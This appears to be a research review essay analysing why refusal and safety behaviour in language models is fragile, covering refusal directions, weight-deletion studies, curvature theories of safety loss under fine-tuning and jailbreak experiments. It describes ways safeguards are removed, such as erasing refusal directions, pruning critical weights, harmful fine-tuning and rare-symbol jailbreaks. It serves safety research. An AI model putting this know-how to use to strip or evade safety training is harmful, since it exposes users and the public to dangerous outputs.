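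Although several directions contribute to refusal, the results don't suggest that it is more robust than the single-direction account implies, since erasing one direction is often enough to get an answer. If the directions were backups for one another, refusal would survive the loss of any one of them. They may instead add to a common total, like the score in the artificial example, with the model refusing only when the total is high enough. Losing any large contribution would then bring many requests below the threshold. If so, spreading the same total over more directions would not by itself make refusal harder to remove.

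Models may also have real backups for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prakash and colleagues (2026) on refusal features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones.

Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of prompt that a model may decline, including requests for help with crimes, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a human being. They calculated a separate refusal direction for each kind in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones have a similarity of 0. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

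Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, however. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. The one for questions about the model's human qualities, for instance, produced refusals stressing that the model is not human. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, but differ in how they make it refuse.

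Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On a mixed set of prompts, erasing the direction for a single kind of refusal usually had a modest effect, turning at most 14.1% of refusals into answers in Gemma. Erasing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1% into answers in Gemma, and 69.5% and 87.1% in the other two models. A single direction can therefore account for most refusals, but only if it is calculated from a broad enough sample. Joad and colleagues also report that erasing the main safety direction nearly ended refusals of safety-related prompts, which is hard to reconcile with their results on the mixed set, where it reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals.

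None of these studies establishes that safety training created the refusal directions. Joad and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that base models already refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. If safety training mostly strengthens a signal the model already had, the small number of directions is better evidence about pretraining than about the safety update.

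### Localization in the middle layers

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) more directly compared a model before and after post-training. Chaudhury ran Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, which have 16 layers each, on 80 pairs of answers, one preferred by human judges and one rejected. Chaudhury then used activation patching, replacing the base model's activations with the tuned model's one layer at a time, to measure how much each replacement raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Replacing activations in the middle layers had the largest effect, and Chaudhury concluded that preference training works through a low-rank change in a few layers.

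This is weak evidence about refusal, because the 80 pairs mix helpfulness with harmlessness and there is only one pair of models. The method also can't show where training changed the weights, because the activations at layer 8 reflect everything the tuned model computed in earlier layers. A peak in the middle could mean that the activations contain the relevant information by that point and that the base model's later layers can still use it.

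The supporting analyses also have problems. A regression meant to identify the influential layers selected only layer 8, and its coefficient was negative, meaning that larger differences between the models at that layer went with smaller gains. Chaudhury also found that four components of the tuned model's activations reproduced the full effect. These components account for about 15% of the variance according to the text, but 98.6% according to the accompanying table. If the table is correct, it is unsurprising that they worked as well as the full activations.

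### Leading directions that serve other kinds of learning

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for safety in the update itself and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. As the previous section described, the leading directions of the alignment and safety updates preserved more of what the models learned in later training than random directions did.

In their tests on Llama-2 7B, the aligned model had an average harmfulness score of 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, and training on harmful answers raised it to 3.41. When they kept only the part of the new update that lay in the leading quarter of the directions, the score was 2.34, compared with 1.91 for a random quarter. Training on mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics from 0.20 to 0.30. When they restricted that update in the same way, accuracy was 0.24 with the leading quarter and 0.23 with a random quarter.

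Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions strengthen useful and harmful learning equally, but in this model they seem to have strengthened harmful learning more. The leading directions preserved about 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions, and 40% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 30%. In Llama-3.2 1B, their advantage over random directions was larger for mathematics. These differences are small and may be partly noise, but "equally" summarizes mixed results. The main conclusion, that the leading directions are not reserved for safety, still holds.

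They also tried to filter harm out of an update. They trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay in the leading alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and accuracy in mathematics. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced mathematical ability faster and harmfulness at about the same rate. This result is a problem for protections against harmful fine-tuning that assume a separate safety subspace exists.

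A third experiment measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and training on mathematics. If safety had its own region in the weights, the greatest overlap should have been between the update that aligned the model and the update that made it harmful again, because they change the same behaviour in opposite ways. One reason for the result could be that the harmful and mathematics updates started from the same aligned model, whereas the alignment update started from the base model. That can't be the whole explanation, because in models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained specifically for safety, the safety update overlapped most with the later mathematics update, even though the two had different starting points.

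The pattern also appeared when safety training used DPO, and when the layers were examined one by one. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems.

### Whether the findings conflict

Wei and colleagues describe safety as sparse and separable, while Ponkshe and colleagues describe it as entangled with general learning. Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether the largest directions of an update were specific to safety. Wei and colleagues took the directions that matter for refusals, excluded everything that everyday answers also needed, and tested whether the remainder was enough to control refusal. Without this exclusion, they found the same entanglement as Ponkshe and colleagues, and accuracy fell to chance.

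The two studies also analyzed different matrices. Wei and colleagues used the complete weights of a finished model, while Ponkshe and colleagues used the weight changes from training, which may not include everything refusal relies on.

The activation results are also compatible, because Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between whole sets of directions, and a difference along a single refusal direction would barely change that overlap.

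Ponkshe and colleagues tested only the leading directions of particular updates and the overlap between updates, which is too narrow to support their conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models. That conclusion also conflicts with the findings of Wei and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues, who identified small sets of directions that separate refusal from most other abilities, at least on standard tests.

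Those tests may miss a lot, as a study of a different behaviour shows. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) used a similar deletion method on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Deleting a tiny set of weights greatly reduced sycophancy and left scores on general benchmarks mostly intact, so by the usual standard those weights were specific to sycophancy. But when they tested behaviour the benchmarks didn't cover, they found that the models had also become less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. The deleted weights had helped the models use new information of any kind.

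Likewise, the evidence that the weights Wei and colleagues identified are specific to safety comes only from comparisons with one set of everyday instructions and six tests. The weights might also serve an ability that nobody measured, such as declining politely when a question has no answer. This is plausible because Joad and colleagues found a shared control for harmful, incomplete and unanswerable requests.

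### Other behaviours with a small critical part

If safety is fragile because it depends on a small part of the model, it matters whether other behaviours do too. Many do, at least in the activations, where refusal is not the only behaviour that a single direction can control. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work that found directions for truth, humour, sentiment, language and topic, among others, and note that such directions can be used to steer a model's output.

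*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison in the weights. It adapts the scoring method from the Llama-2 study for the opposite purpose, to find the weights a model needs to give harmful answers once its refusals have failed. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, deleting 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even under strong jailbreaks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights. General abilities mostly survived, with the largest loss in following instructions. Deleting random weights of similar size, or those next in the ranking, did not have the same effect.

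The method doesn't find a small critical part for everything. When Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, they could not remove the knowledge without damaging other abilities. So the results for harmful answers reflect how models organize that behaviour, not just how the method scores parts of the model.

Training also affects how separable harmful answers are from general ability. In base models, Orgad and colleagues could usually reduce harmful answers only by reducing general ability too. In models with safety training, they could do so with much less loss of general ability. They followed OLMo 3 7B through successive training stages and found that the separation developed gradually, especially after preference training. They point out that this comparison does not fully distinguish the effect of safety training from the effect of more training in general. Still, a version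 of Mistral 7B that had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training showed no such separation once they had disabled its refusals.

Orgad and colleagues caution that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights would not work at all. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, so the deletion had not erased their knowledge of harm. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

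### From deletion to fragility

Deletion experiments show that a behaviour fails when a certain part of the model is removed. If that part is small, the behaviour is vulnerable to someone who knows where the part is and removes it. The experiments don't show whether the behaviour is also vulnerable to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model without removing any of it or targeting the critical part. The freezing test suggests that fine-tuning can break the behaviour without changing the critical weights.

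Wei and colleagues proposed that the sparsity of the critical weights could measure how brittle a model's safety is. A good test of the causal reading would be to check whether models with smaller critical parts lose their safety sooner under the same fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues had only two models from one family, which is too few for this test. Results for two Qwen3 models hint at a counterexample. Deleting a small part of Qwen3-14B hardly affected its refusals, yet the smaller Qwen3-8B was vulnerable in the tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues, as models generally were. But the two models differ in size, and Qwen3-14B may have a small critical part that hasn't been found.

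Comparing refusal with other behaviours gives mixed support to the idea that it is fragile because it depends on a small part of the model. Factual knowledge fits this idea, since Orgad and colleagues found no small, separable part for it and it mostly survives the light fine-tuning that removes refusal. Harmful answering does not fit. Its critical part appears to be thousands of times smaller than the 3% reported for refusal, although the two figures come from different models and versions of the method. If a small critical part were enough to make a behaviour fragile, a little training on everyday instructions should weaken harmful answering as readily as it weakens refusal, but Qi and colleagues found that such training made models give more harmful answers.

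## The argument that concentration makes safety fragile

The causal reading makes four claims:

1. Safety depends on few directions in the weights.
2. A small movement along those directions does a lot of damage.
3. Later training moves the model along them.
4. A safety mechanism spread over more directions would have survived the same training.

The first three claims could explain how safety breaks, but they don't show that concentration is the cause. A behaviour that used thousands of directions could also break if training disturbed enough of them. The causal reading therefore also depends on the claim that a more spread-out mechanism would have survived.

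Springer and colleagues turn the first three claims into a mathematical theory of what happens when someone fine-tunes a safe model on harmless data. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives a related account of jailbreaks, which change the prompt but not the weights.

### Whether safety depends on few directions

Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' deletion experiments as evidence that safety occupies a small subspace of the weights. But each weight is a separate dimension of weight space, so the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues deleted span about 200 million dimensions.

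The theory defines sensitive directions differently, as the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix F, and requires the remaining eigenvalues to sum to almost zero. To check this, Springer and colleagues computed gradients for each weight matrix separately, using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers with a random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply in every type of weight matrix.

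Most of that decline was guaranteed, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. The decline among those 100 is more informative, but the paper doesn't compare it with the decline for other kinds of text.

They also prove that F has low rank if the relevant activations and error signals lie in a small subspace. However, for a square matrix of width 4,096 and a ten-dimensional subspace, their result allows F a rank of up to 40,960, which is small relative to the 16.8 million possible directions but still large in absolute terms.

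A more basic objection is that concentrated curvature is common in neural networks, as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Guo and colleagues found it for science questions as well as for refusals, although it was stronger for refusals. If the abilities that survive fine-tuning also have concentrated curvature, concentration alone can't explain why refusal doesn't survive.

### How much damage a small step does

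Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a set of skills, such as refusing harmful requests or giving accurate medical information. They measure each skill by the average log-probability that the model gives to good answers. The damage Δu is the fall in this average when the weights change by Δθ. For small changes,

Δu ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

If the change has length δ and lies along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ, the damage is ½λδ². Doubling the length quadruples the damage. A change along a direction with eigenvalue 10,000 does 10,000 times as much damage as an equally long change along a direction with eigenvalue 1.

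The formula has no term proportional to the step itself, because Springer and colleagues assume that the starting model is optimal for every alignment skill. Under this assumption, the model's answers match the ideal ones exactly, so no change can improve it. Real models can still improve. When Guo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further safety training on only 256 examples, its attack success rate fell from 6.2% to zero.

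For a model that is not optimal, the damage has an extra term:

Δu ≈ −∇u · Δθ + a quadratic term

Here ∇u is the direction in which the skill improves fastest. For very small steps, the linear term is larger than the quadratic one, so some steps make the model safer and others do damage in proportion to their length. We can then no longer use the eigenvalues of F to identify which small steps are dangerous.

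Springer and colleagues call their assumption stronger than necessary and offer a weaker one in an appendix. The weaker assumption requires the damage from any small step to be at least ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, minus an error proportional to the cube of the step's length. It doesn't require perfect answers, but it still requires ∇u to be zero, a condition that real models violate. If ∇u were not zero, a small step along it would improve the skill by more than the error term allows.

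Some evidence also suggests that refusal is not especially sharp in a safe model. Guo and colleagues found that training on about 10,000 safety examples made the largest eigenvalue of F for refusals roughly 100 times smaller in most layers. This is partly expected mathematically, because when a refusal's probability is already close to 1, small weight changes hardly affect its log-probability. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the largest eigenvalue in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose by a factor of 11.2. But they measured this after refusal had already weakened, and less confident refusals tend to have larger gradients, so the weakening may have caused the increase in sharpness.

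Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested sharpness more directly by adding random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Safety stayed at its original level for small changes, then collapsed almost at once when the changes passed a certain size. They call the safe region a "safety basin". General ability was highest at the original weights and declined gradually as the changes grew. So safety held up better than general ability under small random changes.

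A flat region followed by a sharp change doesn't look like a quadratic curve, but the two results can be reconciled. Peng and colleagues counted how many of 80 harmful requests got an answer without typical refusal phrases. As the weights move, the log-probability of a refusal could fall smoothly for some distance before another answer became more likely and this count changed. If so, the quadratic formula may be accurate near the original weights but of little use for predicting how far they can move before a user would notice any loss of safety.

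### Why an unrelated update should miss

If safety depends on few directions, fine-tuning on an unrelated task ought to be harmless. Springer and colleagues show this by treating the update as a random direction in a model with n weights. If d of the directions are sensitive, the expected share of the update's squared length that falls in them is d/n. For 100 sensitive directions in an 8-billion-parameter model,

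d/n = 100 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000000125

or one part in 80 million. If the sensitive directions all have the same curvature and the others have none, a random update does on average one 80-millionth of the damage of an equally long update that lies entirely in the sensitive directions.

The result depends heavily on d, the number of dimensions in the sensitive subspace. If d were 200 million, as the deletion experiments suggest for a 7-billion-parameter model, about 3% of a random update's squared length would fall in that subspace. It would then be much less surprising that harmless training damages safety.

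Springer and colleagues start from the small value of d. They conclude that real updates are not random because fine-tuning on harmless data damages safety. The safety basin results fit this conclusion, since small random changes left safety intact while fine-tuning on harmful data took models out of the basin.

### How training could bend towards the sensitive directions

If the gradient of the new task points partly along the sensitive directions, training moves the model along them from the start. The distance the model drifts along them grows in proportion to training time t, and the damage grows as t².

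Springer and colleagues are more interested in the case where the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. They treat training as a smooth path that always runs downhill on the fine-tuning loss. If g is the gradient of that loss at the start and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the change in the weights after a short time is

θ(t) − θ* ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term is a straight line in the initial direction, and the second describes how the path bends. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one.

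A model with only two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Suppose safety depends only on y, with curvature λ = 100, and the fine-tuning loss is

L = −x − xy

Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0, where the loss has no slope along y, so the first step changes only x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training begins to move y. Early in training, at time t, x ≈ t and y ≈ t²/2, and the damage to safety is ½ × 100 × y².

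| Training time | Drift in y | Damage to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00125 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Springer and colleagues propose that, early in training, drift grows with the square of training time and damage grows with the square of drift, so damage grows with the fourth power of training time. Under this quartic law, doubling the training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the damage by 16.

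The paper's general result depends on an "alignment instability condition" with three parts. The curvature of the skill must be concentrated in a few directions, the fine-tuning gradient must start nearly perpendicular to them, and the bending term Hg must have a component in those directions whose curvature-weighted size is at least γ. When all three hold, the paper calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable".

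The inevitability comes from the requirement on Hg, which is assumed, not derived. In the two-weight example, I could only make safety drift by including the term xy in the loss. With the loss L = −x + y², training would never change y. If Hg pointed in a random direction, it would miss a small subspace, just as a random update does. So the theory shows how harmless training could reach a small subspace, but it doesn't explain why training should so often curve toward it.

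The step from t² drift to t⁴ damage also has a gap. The proof subtracts an error term that grows as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for short times. Its lower bound on the damage can therefore be negative, in which case it doesn't show that any damage occurs. The law holds when the damage is exactly quadratic, as in the two-weight example, but the general case needs a further condition to keep the error small.

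Springer and colleagues present the law as an explanation for sudden safety failures. It fits models that seem stable for a while and then fail, because damage that grows as t⁴ starts very slowly. A tenth of the way through the early period, the damage has reached only 1/10,000 of its size at the end of that period, compared with 1/100 if it grows as t². The law fits less well with another finding they cite, a sharp loss of refusals within five training steps. Direct overlap between the gradient and the sensitive directions would explain that loss more simply.

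### Where fine-tuning actually goes

Springer and colleagues tested whether harmful updates overlap more with the sensitive directions. They did not measure γ, which they say would take too much computation, or test whether damage grows as t⁴. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets, with full fine-tuning and with rank-64 LoRA adapters. Another model then graded the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

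| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
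| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes that every kind of fine-tuning made the models more harmful. That is true of full fine-tuning, but training adapters on dialogue summaries or mathematics did not raise Llama's score.

They also used the compressed version of F to compute an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, for each update. After full fine-tuning, the scores for risky financial advice and bad medical advice were similar to those for openly harmful answers, and the scores for the harmless datasets were much lower. This is the paper's best evidence that damaging updates move along sensitive directions.

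The overlap score worked for data with bad content but did poorly on harmless-looking data that breaks safety, which is what the theory sets out to explain. The selected Alpaca examples are ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resemble those of harmful data. They damaged safety about as much as the bad advice did, but their overlap score did not clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. School mathematics also did a lot of damage to Qwen3, despite belonging to the low-overlap group. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection may have added too much noise, or that Alpaca is too varied.

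With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that adapters introduce new leading directions, which would make the original F a poor guide. The score also grows with the square of the update's size, so a high value may partly reflect a larger change to the weights.

Other studies also show that fine-tuning can break safety without directly opposing it. Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them still raised the attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Direct conflict with safety evidently makes the damage worse, but removing most of that conflict does not prevent the damage. This is compatible with a fine-tuning path that starts outside the sensitive directions and bends into them, though low similarity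 to harmful gradients doesn't guarantee that the path started outside them.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared harmful updates with the alignment direction, which they defined as the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned version. They trained Llama-2 7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The resulting updates were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.00063. The model stayed safe when they moved its weights a long way along the alignment direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved them along the harmful direction.

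If fine-tuning broke safety by reversing the safety update, the similarity would have been clearly negative, and it was not. This result and the freezing test, in which fine-tuning broke refusal without changing the critical weights, both count against the simplest version of the claim about later training. The similarity result does not refute Springer and colleagues, because the directions to which refusal is most sensitive may not be the ones in which safety training moved the weights.

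Yang and colleagues go further and argue that harmful updates are more perpendicular to the alignment direction than random directions, which had a similarity of 0.0085. That baseline looks too high for a whole model. Two random directions among 7 billion weights should have a similarity of about 0.00001 by Peng and colleagues' formula, √(2/(πn)). The comparison probably used much smaller pieces of the model, so it is hard to say what similarity to expect by chance.

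*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps its geometric structure after fine-tuning, and proposes that safety behaviour moves to less influential regions of the weights rather than disappearing. If that structure is stable, it supports the simplifying assumption in Springer and colleagues' main proof that the sensitive directions stay fixed during training.

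### The version for prompts

A jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so it can't move them along sensitive directions. Jain and colleagues propose that it works by not triggering the safety update. They studied this mainly in a small artificial setting, where they could control exactly which inputs were unsafe.

Jain and colleagues used a model with about three million parameters and six layers. Each input combined two symbols for operations with a string of text symbols generated by a formal grammar, and the model had to apply the operations to the string. The operations stand for verbs such as "design" and the strings for objects such as "bicycle" or "bomb". An operation could be safe with one kind of string and unsafe with another, so the model had to consider the combination. Safety training taught it to answer unsafe combinations with a single empty symbol, the equivalent of a refusal.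 The researchers compared supervised training on the preferred answers, DPO, and unlearning, which also penalizes the unsafe answers.

Jain and colleagues then examined the update ΔW to the first matrix of the MLP module, mostly in the last two layers. Its leading input directions responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output directions lay mostly in the null space of the original matrix's transpose, which means that the original matrix could not produce them. This is what the researchers mean by safety training sending unsafe inputs towards a null space. The update therefore gave unsafe inputs a new component that safe inputs lacked, and the activations separated into a safe and an unsafe cluster. The unsafe cluster also became much more concentrated, with a single direction accounting for about 62% of its total spread, measured by singular values, against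 12% for the safe cluster.

Part of the null-space result follows from the shape of the matrix. It turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions, and even a random update would have about three quarters of its squared length outside that span. The comparison with ordinary instruction training is more informative, because a much smaller share of the instruction-training updates lay outside the span of the original outputs.

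After safety training, the model gave the empty answer to more than 99% of plain unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues then tried several kinds of jailbreak. At the higher of two learning rates, a jailbreak that paired a safe operation with an unsafe one succeeded 27% of the time against unlearning, 32% against DPO and 88% against supervised training. Another mixed safe and unsafe text, and a third represented familiar operations with symbols that had never appeared in safety training, much as a user might translate a harmful request into a rare language. These two succeeded at least 96% of the time against all three methods.

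When a jailbreak succeeded, its activations resembled those of safe inputs, and the safety update ΔW barely responded to it. Jain and colleagues analyzed only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe inputs was likely. But the result also places the failure in the update itself, which left later layers little to override.

They checked parts of this account in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with simple prompts such as "design" paired with "cycle" or "bomb". The chat models separated safe from unsafe prompts more clearly than the pretrained models did. In Llama-2, the weight changes again lay largely outside the original matrices' outputs, and the activations for unsafe prompts shifted more than those for safe ones. However, Meta had not released an instruction-tuned Llama-2 without safety training, so the ΔW in this check is the difference between the chat and pretrained models and includes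 everything the model learned about following instructions.

The artificial experiments show that a safety update can be too selective, but low rank need not be the reason. Safety training never paired the held-out symbols with a refusal, so an update with 50 strong directions, trained on the same examples, might also have failed to respond to those symbols. Safety here depends on which inputs the update responds to, and we can't infer that from its rank.

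Another of their experiments separates robustness from rank. Jain and colleagues multiplied the safety update by a factor α:

W = W_before + αΔW

Setting α = 1 gives the model that safety training produced. For supervised training, raising α to as much as 1.5 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks with little loss on safe inputs. Multiplying a matrix by 1.5 changes neither its rank nor its stable rank, so the model became more robust while its safety update stayed exactly as concentrated. The activations for unsafe inputs even became more concentrated along one direction as α increased. DPO and unlearning did not show the same improvement, and the model is tiny, but the result is difficult to explain if concentration alone determines fragility. It is also another example of a safety-trained model that was not optimal, since a further step in the same direction made it safer.

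### Whether a more spread-out mechanism would survive

None of these experiments compares two models that differ only in how concentrated their safety is. Springer and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data, and Jain and colleagues varied the training method and the strength of the update. The claim that a more spread-out mechanism would have survived therefore depends on theory, and the theoretical support is mixed.

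Suppose the curvature of refusal adds up to 100. If it all lies in one direction, a step of length 0.1 along that direction causes damage of ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. If it is spread evenly over 100 directions, each has a curvature of 1, and a step of the same length within them causes damage of only 0.005. The step would have to be ten times as long to cause the same damage. Spreading the curvature would therefore help against an update aimed at the sensitive directions.

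Spreading safety more widely would not help against a random update. Springer and colleagues prove that the expected damage from a random step depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 100 in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between an aimed update and a random one. Its position depends on how strongly it bends towards the sensitive directions, which nobody has measured. Spreading safety could also change how strongly it bends, since there would be more sensitive directions to bend towards.

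The formula also leaves out real backups for refusal, which seem to be the kind of spreading most likely to help. The quadratic formula adds up the damage along different eigenvectors. If the model had backups, the curvature around the original weights would be low in every direction, and we couldn't tell from it how many backups there were or how far training would have to go to disable them.

Springer and colleagues propose methods that track the sensitive directions during fine-tuning and limit how far the training path bends into them. They do not recommend spreading safety out, and they doubt that anything developers do before releasing a model can remove the fragility. Guo and colleagues do call for training that distributes safety "more deeply", but they did not build such a model or test whether it would be less fragile.

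## The argument that low rank reflects a simple behaviour

The symptom reading starts from the training data, in which the model should decline harmful requests on any topic, usually in similar words. If nearly every example requires the same correction, there is little need for training to move the weights in many directions, and the low rank could result from the data alone.

### Why uniform targets give low-rank gradients

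Take one weight matrix W, which turns an input activation x into an output y = Wx. During training, the software works out how fast the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the target text) would change with each number in y. This list of rates is the error signal, δ. The entry of W in row i and column j multiplies the jth number of x and adds the result to the ith number of y, so the loss changes with that entry at the rate δᵢxⱼ. Together these rates form the outer product δxᵀ, a matrix of rank 1. Each token contributes one such matrix, and the gradient for a batch of text is their sum:

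G = δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + δ₃x₃ᵀ + …

Suppose there are two inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 3), and both have the error signal (1, 0). Then

G = [[2, 1], [0, 0]] + [[1, 3], [0, 0]] = [[3, 4], [0, 0]]

The second row is zero, so G has rank 1 even though the inputs point in different directions. If the second input has the error signal (0, 1) instead,

G = [[2, 1], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [1, 3]] = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

and the rank is 2. In general, if every error signal is a multiple of one vector u, the sum collapses to u multiplied by a weighted total of the inputs. It then has rank 1 at most, however many prompts the batch contains and however varied they are.

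Refusals should produce similar error signals, at least at the model's final output, where the error signal is the predicted probability of each token, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. If a model without safety training would begin nearly every answer with "Sure" and the training answers begin with "Sorry", the error signal is close to +1 for "Sure" and −1 for "Sorry" every time. With mathematics problems, the correct next token varies from problem to problem, so the error signal does too.

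This argument is weaker for the rest of the model. Error signals pass back through the later layers to reach the earlier ones. The later layers respond differently to different prompts, so signals that are identical at the output can differ by the middle of the model. Refusals also become less uniform after the opening words, since a good reply to a request about counterfeiting, for example, will probably mention counterfeiting.

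*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured the gradients that refusals produce in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 20 largest singular values accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. The output directions of the gradient from a single general refusal also overlapped with those of the average gradient over a whole safety dataset, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

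Both figures need a comparison with other text. A short conversation has few tokens, so its gradient is a sum of few outer products whatever the subject. Large sets of directions also overlap by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe safety gradients as the most concentrated, but their figures for the four models cover only safety gradients. Guo and colleagues' comparison of refusals with answers to science questions is more useful. They found that the Fisher information was more concentrated for refusals. If the shared wording of refusals explains this, that would be a problem for a claim about safety in general, but it is what we would expect under the symptom reading.

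### Why the total update can still have a high rank

The final update can have a high rank even if the gradient at each step has a low rank. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026), a paper on training models from scratch, shows that a gradient that is a sum of B outer products has a rank of at most B, while a running average of t such gradients can have a rank of up to tB. With 64 outer products per step, this limit reaches 4,096 after 64 steps.

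Random variation between batches can also raise the stable rank. Suppose each step moves a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 1 unit along a fixed direction that makes the model refuse, and adds random noise of size 10 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) spread over all directions. The consistent part grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number because it partly cancels out. After 100 steps both have size 100, and the stable rank is about 2.

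If the model instead learns to refuse after ten steps but training continues to step 100, the consistent part stops growing at size 10 while the noise still reaches size 100. The stable rank is then about 100. In both runs, the model learns to refuse through the same single direction. These numbers are only illustrative, but full safety fine-tuning could similarly produce the stable ranks of 40 to 100 that Xue and Mirzasoleiman found, even if refusal needs only one direction.

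The noise should shrink once the model refuses confidently, because the error signals shrink. But the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, partly cancels this effect. Developers usually use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

This division can also raise the rank directly. For example, the gradient [[1, 2], [2, 4]] has rank 1. If each entry's typical size equals its current size, the optimizer turns the gradient into [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which still has rank 1. If the last entry has fluctuated more in the past and has a typical size of 8, the result is [[1, 1], [1, 0.5]], which has rank 2. But its stable rank is only 1.02, so one direction still dominates.

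*Train High, Ship Low* (2026), a paper on sending weight updates between machines, proves that AdamW can produce a full-rank update even if every gradient is a positive multiple of the same rank-1 matrix. The proof assumes that the matrix's entries are non-zero and varied enough. The paper describes uneven histories like the one above as more important in practice.

A high-rank safety update therefore doesn't count against the symptom reading. But because that reading is compatible with both high and low ranks, the update's rank gives it little support. The case for it depends on the sufficient rank.

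### Two explanations of fragility

On the symptom reading, low rank does not make safety fragile, so something else must. One possibility is that refusal is low-rank because it is simple, while safety is fragile for an unrelated reason. Another is that the simplicity of the training target causes both the low rank and the fragility. If training rewards the model merely for linking some sign of harm to an opening apology, the model may learn only that link. The link needs few directions, and if later training breaks it, the model has learned no other way to handle the request safely.

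The common-cause form is harder to tell apart from the causal reading, because both predict that models with lower-rank safety updates tend to lose their safety more easily. Only the causal reading predicts that spreading the same simple refusal behaviour over more directions would make safety harder to remove.

The separate cause may be the one Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026). They argue that safety training gives a strong signal for the first few tokens of an answer and a weak one for later tokens, because the early tokens influence everything that follows. As evidence, they measured how far the predictions of safety-trained models differ from those of base models at each position, using KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the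 divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on.

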